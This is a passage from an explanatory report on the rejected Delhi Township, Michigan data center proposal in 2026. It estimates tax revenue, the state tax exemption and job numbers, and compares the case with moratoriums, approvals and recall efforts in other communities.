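| $22 billion (700 MW at Saline's value per MW) | $149 million | $74 million |
| $31 billion (1 GW at Saline's value per MW) | $213 million | $106 million |

An estimate of $50 million a year fits the announced price well, since it falls between the full tax and the abated tax. If the price left out most of the computers, $50 million a year was too low. If the $50 million was instead a 20-year total for all property taxes, it would come to $2.5 million a year, which is far too low. Tax rates in Delhi differ from those in Saline, and computers lose taxable value quickly, but neither could plausibly explain such a large gap.

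The other reasonable reading is that the $50 million was the township's own share over many years. Of the $147 million a year that the Saline project would pay, $105 million would go to state and local education and $27 million to the county, leaving about 10% for the township and everyone else. At the announced price, a similar split in Delhi would leave $3.4 million to $6.8 million a year, reaching $50 million in roughly 7 to 15 years.

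Not all of the education money would have reached local classrooms. Michigan guarantees schools a certain amount per pupil, and the state contributes less when local property taxes bring in more. According to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*, Saline officials explained that most of the school revenue would go through this formula instead of directly to district budgets. Oracle (2025) still promised $8 million a year for schools in the area.

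A data center can bring in a lot of tax revenue relative to a township's budget. The developer in Saline Township predicted that the township's own property tax revenue would rise from about $754,000 a year to nearly $3 million by 2028. Delhi has many more residents and a larger budget, so the same increase would have made less difference there.

Delhi would have had some bargaining power over an abatement, because a company needs the township's approval to get one. In Van Buren Township, for example, the township granted Google a 12-year abatement on a $7.8 billion project, and Google agreed to pay $15.4 million for local capital projects, according to the Belleville Area Independent. If the abatement halves the tax and Saline's tax rate applies, Google would save about $27 million a year and recover its payment in about seven months.

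### The state tax exemption

Michigan also exempts large data centers from its 6% sales and use taxes on equipment. The Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Sales & Use Tax Exemption* lists the main conditions. A company must invest at least $250 million and create at least 30 jobs that pay 150% or more of the regional median wage. It cannot also receive a local property tax abatement unless the local government approves one by resolution. The exemption began in April 2025 and runs through 2050, or through 2065 on former power plant sites and on polluted or disused land covered by a redevelopment plan, according to the corporation's *Enterprise data center guidelines*.

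If half of Delhi's $10 billion had gone on exempt equipment, the tax exemption would have been worth $300 million, not counting later replacements. With the minimum of 30 jobs, that would have been $10 million per job. Michigan Public's *As data centers expand in Michigan, so do environmental and economic concerns* (2026) cites an estimate that the incentives could cost the state $90 million by 2065. A single project like Delhi's could have cost several times that.

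The state would not necessarily have lost the full $300 million, because the company might have built in another state if Michigan had charged the tax. But any qualifying project could get the exemption, including those that would have come to Michigan anyway. The Citizens Research Council suggests that a partial exemption might be enough to attract investment and would discourage speculative proposals.

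Legislators from both parties have tried to repeal the tax exemption. Companies had claimed $13 million under it by December 2025, when one group announced a repeal bill, according to Michigan Chronicle's *Tax Breaks for Michigan Data Centers Under Fire from Bipartisan Coalition*. In September 2026, State Senator Jim Runestad was planning another repeal bill (Ford, 2026, *Michigan Data Center Tax Breaks Could Be Repealed Under New State Legislation*). No repeal is known to have passed by early December 2026, so the exemption appears to still be in force.

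### Jobs

Most of the work would have come during construction. The Saline developers expect 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on the site and 1,500 jobs across the county, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). A large project has more than 1,000 workers on site at its busiest, according to the Citizens Research Council. Many construction workers would probably have commuted from elsewhere in the region or stayed for a few months, which would have helped hotels and restaurants but done little for residents looking for a career.

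Scaling the developers' figure of 450 permanent jobs by power use gives about 230 jobs for a 700 MW data center and 325 for a 1 GW one. These estimates are probably optimistic, since Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Facts over fear* puts a typical hyperscale site at about 100 permanent jobs, and Michigan Public cites a range of 10 to 100 for most data centers. A reasonable guess for Delhi is 100 to 300 permanent jobs.

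Construction work should still count as a benefit. If 2,500 people work for two years, they do 5,000 years of work, as much as 250 permanent employees do in 20 years. Two years of well-paid work close to home could be worth a great deal to an electrician in Lansing.

However, the project would have created far fewer lasting jobs per dollar than LEAP's earlier projects. LEAP's figures for those projects work out to about $720,000 of investment per direct job. Even with 300 permanent employees, the data center would have cost more than $33 million per job. It would also have bought little from local suppliers once it was running. A factory on the same land would probably have employed more people and supported more local businesses, if LEAP could have found a company willing to build one.

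## How does Delhi Township compare with other places?

Delhi's moratorium was one of dozens in Michigan, and several communities had fought for months over specific projects before Lighthouse appeared. Few of those fights ended as quickly as Delhi's.

### How many communities and projects?

In the latest statewide count, Michigan Public reported on 29 June 2026 that at least 52 Michigan communities had adopted moratoriums. A Bridge Michigan headline put the number at 19 or more in February, and WKAR counted at least 27 at the end of that month. Macomb Daily's *As data center moratoriums stack up* (2026) reported a tally of 51 cities and townships in late April.

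The number of moratoriums has presumably changed since June. The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026) reported a new one in November, and some of the older ones will have expired. The business news site PYMNTS reports that they last from 90 days to two years.

Fifty-two communities make up only about 3% of Michigan's roughly 1,770 townships, cities and villages. The places in the April tally covered nearly 1,500 square miles, a little under 3% of the state's land. A developer turned away from one township could still try many others, provided those places had enough electricity.

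A University of Michigan survey points to a far higher figure. In CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*, 39% of local governments reported having a moratorium and another 33% were considering one. Among townships alone, 41% reported having one, or about 500 townships if that share held statewide. Reporters surely miss some small townships, but probably not hundreds. The survey may have asked this question only in places where data centers had already come up, so 52 is safer to use as a minimum.

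Moratoriums were more common around Lansing, so a developer who left Delhi could not simply have moved to a neighboring community. *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (Nelson, 2026) covers the city's moratorium. Baldori Law's *Michigan Data Center Project Tracker* (2026) lists two more in the region, and Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* describes Meridian Township's.

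| Place | County | When the pause ends | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Township | Ingham | November 2026, unless the board extended it | Michigan Public |
| City of Lansing | Mostly Ingham | 25 January 2027 | Nelson |
| Eagle Township | Clinton | 17 February 2027, or earlier if new rules take effect | Baldori Law |
| Williamstown Township | Ingham | Late February 2027, unless the board extends it or adopts rules first | Baldori Law |
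| Delhi Township | Ingham | April 2027 | Ellis and Klemm |

Most of these pauses end before Delhi's does, so developers may return to the region early in 2027.

Nobody seems to keep a full tally of the projects Michigan communities have approved, refused or driven away. The news site The Gander counted at least 30 AI-related projects built or in the works, according to Michigan Public. Bridge Michigan reported that in August an activist group was following fights in more than 34 communities.

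The better-known projects have had mixed outcomes. The Saline data center is under construction. Van Buren and Lyon townships have approved large projects, and the city of Southfield has approved a 100 MW one on just 13 acres, according to The Gander's *How many AI data centers are planned in Michigan*. In Augusta Township, about 90% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning for a data center in August, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026). Lighthouse withdrew from Delhi, and a couple of other developers in the state had pulled back by February, a reporter told WKAR.

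Even a careful tally would date quickly, because a refused project can still go ahead, as Saline's did.

### Van Buren Township

On 14 October 2026, two weeks before Delhi rejected its data center, Van Buren Township's planning commission voted 5-1 to approve the final site plan for Google's. The vote was the last major permitting hurdle for what would be Michigan's second hyperscale data center, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026). Google expects the center to start drawing power by late 2027.

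House gives the project's size as 1 GW, the same as the upper estimate for Delhi's data center. CommercialSearch's figure of 2.7 GW seems to describe the new grid resources, such as power plants and batteries, in Google's deal with the utility DTE.

The 282-acre site lies between two interstate highways, four miles west of the Detroit airport. Panattoni was the developer, but it is unclear who owned the land when the commission voted. The commission was reviewing a site plan, not a rezoning, so the existing zoning apparently already allowed a data center.

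The most important difference between Van Buren and Delhi is probably how much freedom each had to refuse. *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport* (Smotrich-Barr, 2026) explains that local zoning boards have to approve a project that meets the rules. Van Buren residents objected strongly, but the commission could not refuse the plan for that reason alone. Delhi's board had much more freedom because Lighthouse needed it to change the zoning.

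Van Buren's commissioners also knew they were dealing with Google. Several praised the company's willingness to limit noise, and one, Medina Atchinson, said that if the township was getting a data center, Google was the company to have. In Delhi, the end user was unnamed, so nobody could make a similar judgment.

The Van Buren project was approved even though the public did not at first know of Google's role. The Delhi Township proposal lasted thirteen days, despite its backers' promise of "radical transparency." Zoning explains much of the difference, so the comparison does not show that secrecy works. But LEAP's openness was clearly not enough to win consent for a project that needed a rezoning and had no design to discuss.

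Google's tax break caused a separate fight. Wayne County's executive, Warren Evans, vetoed a package of tax incentives and community benefits, but the county commissioners overrode him on 1 October (Kast and Oldani, 2026, *Wayne County commissioners override veto to approve Google data center tax incentives*). Government Technology reported an estimated value of $124 million for the township's abatement. Over 12 years that is about $10 million a year, well below the $27 million that Saline's tax rate would imply, perhaps because computers lose taxable value quickly. At the lower figure, Google's tax savings would cover its $15.4 million payment for local projects in about a year and a half.

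State regulators approved wetland permits in August and a 20-year electricity contract on 1 October. Some neighbors were already complaining of construction noise and dust by the October vote.

### Lowell Township

Lowell Township, near Grand Rapids, neither approved nor blocked the $1 billion data center campus that Microsoft is considering at the township's Covenant Business Park. In March 2026, Microsoft was still considering whether to buy land there.

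The public knew of the plan by January at the latest, when Planet Detroit reported that Microsoft had asked to pause the rezoning of its third data center site in West Michigan, apparently the Lowell one, so that it could talk to residents. LEAP later proposed something similar in Delhi, but in Microsoft's case residents knew which company would use the data center, and the township had a rezoning process to pause.

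In May, Lowell's board voted 5-2 against a moratorium, although many residents had asked for one. Trustee Andy Vander Ziel, who voted no, wanted to bring in experts before deciding on further steps. The board then formed a committee to draft a data center ordinance. Some people at the meeting booed and called for recalls.

A day later, Meridian Township's board voted unanimously for its six-month moratorium. Michigan Public's headline describes this as rejecting data centers, which slightly overstates the decision. No developer had approached Meridian, and its supervisor, Scott Hendrickson, wanted rules in place in case one did. Delhi was in the same position when it adopted its moratorium in April.

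Lowell's choice carries more risk than Delhi's. If Microsoft proceeds before the ordinance is ready, the board will have to judge the project under rules that weren't written for hyperscale data centers. But the board kept Microsoft in talks and may get better terms as a result. Lowell is not known to have made a final decision by early December.

### Mason

The nearby city of Mason tried to prepare for data centers by regulating them early. Its council began working on rules in late 2025 and adopted them on 2 February 2026. The rules created a special zoning district with noise limits and requirements for screening and setbacks (minimum distances between buildings and property lines). According to WKAR, nearly everyone who spoke during an hour and 45 minutes of public comment was opposed. One resident, Megan Short, called the ordinance "the welcome mat" for data centers.

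Residents then collected enough signatures to suspend the ordinance. The council had to either repeal it or put it to voters in November, and voted 4-2 for repeal, according to FOX 47 News' *Mason City Council Votes to Repeal Data Center Ordinance* (2026).

Meanwhile, a developer wanted to build a hyperscale data center on nearly 400 acres of privately owned farmland in Vevay Township, outside Mason. By June, residents had opposed the plan for months. The data center would use Mason's utilities, so the city proposed a conditional land transfer under the state's Public Act 425, according to WKAR's *Mason data center proposal seeks conditional land transfer from Vevay Township* (2026). The city and the township would have shared the tax revenue.

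Vevay's board voted unanimously not to discuss it. The landowner turned to annexation, which would move the farmland from the township into the city of Mason. According to WKAR's *Mason supports annexation of Vevay Township land for data center* (2026), the city backed the landowner's right to seek annexation and expected the project to more than double its tax base. City manager Deborah Stuart argued that Vevay could not oppose annexation because the two governments had already agreed to set the land aside for development. She said the city had not discussed that agreement publicly out of respect for the township, which may not have reassured residents who were already suspicious.

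By mid-August the landowner had applied to the state for annexation. Mason held a town hall on 14 September that drew protesters. A week later, the city decided to examine whether it could decline the land if the state approved the request (Roth 2026, *Mason to examine whether it can decline annexation*). In October it postponed a complete rewrite of its zoning until new council members take office in 2027 (Roth 2026, *Mason postpones consideration of zoning rewrite until new City Council seated*). The state is not known to have ruled on the annexation.

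Delhi needs permanent zoning rules before its moratorium ends, and its board could face the same anger that Mason did when it writes them. Lawyers advise townships to write an ordinance because it is the best protection against a lawsuit, but residents may reasonably see one as permission to build.

If a township refuses a project, the developer can also try to have a city annex the land. The idea has come up in Mason and in the city of Saline. Planet Detroit reported that Saline's mayor, Brian Marl, said large companies had asked in 2025 about building on nearby township land and then joining the city. The owner of the Delhi site would probably find this difficult. Michigan law protects many charter townships from annexation, and Delhi seems likely to qualify. Lansing, the obvious city to join, has its own moratorium until late January.

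### Attempts to recall officials

At least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities had faced recall efforts over data centers by 21 August 2026, according to Bridge Michigan. Apparently only one of them, Mason council member Elaine Ferris, was due to face a recall vote in November.

Ferris had served on the council for 18 years. She got into trouble for voting for Mason's data center ordinance, which she says was meant to protect the city. "We have zero power to prevent this," she told Bridge Michigan. It is unclear whether voters removed her.

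Most of the other attempts stalled on procedure. In Michigan, a county election commission must approve a petition's wording before organizers can collect signatures. Ingham County's clerk, Barb Byrum, rejected signed petitions against Mason's mayor because their wording did not match the approved version, according to WKAR's *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor* (2026). The organizers had to start again and are now aiming for the May 2027 ballot. They kept copies of the signed petitions, so they know whom to ask for new signatures.

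In June, the Kent County Elections Commission approved seven petitions to remove three Lowell Township officials (Meyer, 2026, *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances*). None led to a vote in November. Residents of Augusta Township filed petitions against all seven board members, but these also missed the November ballot, even though the residents had won their referendum by a large margin. In May, organizers in Lyon Township were considering another attempt.

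An attempt in Saline Township also failed. It targeted the supervisor, Tom Hammond, and other board members who had supported the settlement with the developer. Hammond agreed that residents sometimes overestimate officials' power to stop a data center.

Recalls have succeeded in other states. Voters in one district of Independence, Missouri, removed councilman John Perkins on 1 September after he voted for data center tax incentives (Schwentker, 2026, *Independence councilman recalled by voters in his district*). The recall won 68% of the vote (Common Dreams, 2026, *Voters in Missouri City Overwhelmingly Vote to Recall Councilman*).

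A recall campaign can affect officials even if it never reaches the ballot. Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan told Bridge Michigan that communities could lose experienced officials and that residents may become less willing to serve on boards and planning commissions. Recall campaigns also give board members a personal reason to oppose a data center early. Delhi's board voted no within three days, so there was little reason to start a recall over the project. Its members might well have faced one if they had agreed to six months of talks with Lighthouse.

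### The 2026 election

The Delhi announcement came a week before Michigan voters elected a new governor and the entire state legislature. WKAR was already covering data centers as a campaign issue in February. Republican John James and Democrat Jocelyn Benson, who were running for governor, later debated the issue.

Both parties were campaigning against data centers but disagreed about what to do, and the disagreements did not neatly follow party lines. State Senator Jim Runestad, a Republican, wanted a statewide halt. He said residents needed immediate assurance that they would not wake up to plans for a data center near their homes, according to The Livingston Post. The Senate Democrats who sponsored new regulations preferred local pauses, while some House Democrats had joined Republicans in backing a statewide one.

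Some politicians still defended the industry. State Representative Joey Andrews, a Democrat, told Michigan Public that the state's existing law already dealt with many of the concerns and was bringing in renewable energy and power storage that could lower rates. He blamed a "wall of false information" on social media for the public's mood. Michigan Republicans who wanted a halt disagreed with President Trump, who had said that places that reject data centers would end up poor.

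The timing was poor for LEAP and Lighthouse. About six months of the moratorium remained, and waiting until after the election would have delayed them by little more than a week. Candidates would then have had less reason to comment, and the board could have considered the plan more calmly.

But the election probably affected the tone more than the result. The board would most likely have opposed the project at any point in 2026. Delhi had adopted its moratorium in April, and the supervisor was not on the ballot. By September, most local officials in Michigan saw data centers as a negative and wanted the state to do more (French 2026, *Survey*).

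The election may matter more to what happens next. The data center bills introduced in 2026 will expire when Michigan's two-year legislative session ends in December, unless legislators pass them first. The new governor and legislature take office in January and could start again with similar bills, but Delhi cannot count on having new state rules before its moratorium ends in April.

One of the clearest votes against data centers that day was in Piqua, a small city in Ohio. *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026) reports that voters overwhelmingly chose to recall three city commissioners and prohibit data center development. A Michigan township that copied the ban would risk a lawsuit over exclusionary zoning.

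### The rest of the country

It is unclear how many data centers local opposition has blocked or delayed across the United States, and any total would depend heavily on what counted as a project. A list of blocked investment could include the $10 billion proposed in Delhi, although no company had agreed to spend the money. It could also include data centers that developers later build in another county.

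Like Delhi, Upper Merion Township in Pennsylvania rejected a data center proposal in 2026. The plans, which its board turned down in August, called for five data centers near Philadelphia with more than 4.6 million square feet of space, according to WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia*. The developer, Brian O'Neill, had estimated that they would bring in $55.4 million a year in local taxes, most of it for schools. More than 17,000 people had signed a petition against them.

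The arguments at the meeting were similar to those in Delhi. A board member accused O'Neill of "bullying", much as Eddie Montemayor later accused Lighthouse. O'Neill and his attorney complained that the board had already made up its mind, and Gary Dorris said roughly the same about Delhi's township manager.

However, Upper Merion had formal applications to reject and could point to specific faults in them. Its board chair, Tina Garzillo, said O'Neill had not supplied plans for traffic, landscaping, emergencies or sewers, and called the data centers "speculative and conceptual". Delhi's project was even more speculative, but its board cited public opposition instead. Upper Merion may have to defend its decision in court, because O'Neill said he planned to appeal, but its reasons should be easier to defend than Delhi's. Delhi's board avoided the risk of an appeal by acting before Lighthouse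 had applied.

In some places, local officials have received threats over data centers and police have arrested residents at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). In Marshall, a Michigan city about 40 miles southwest of Delhi, a data center dispute led to what Bridge Michigan described as "credible" death threats against the city council. Hammond, in Saline Township, received hostile messages accusing officials of taking bribes.

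Delhi's dispute is not known to have led to any threats or arrests. The board's quick vote may have helped, since it left residents and officials on the same side. In Mason and Saline, people directed much of their anger at local officials, who had to keep meeting with them.
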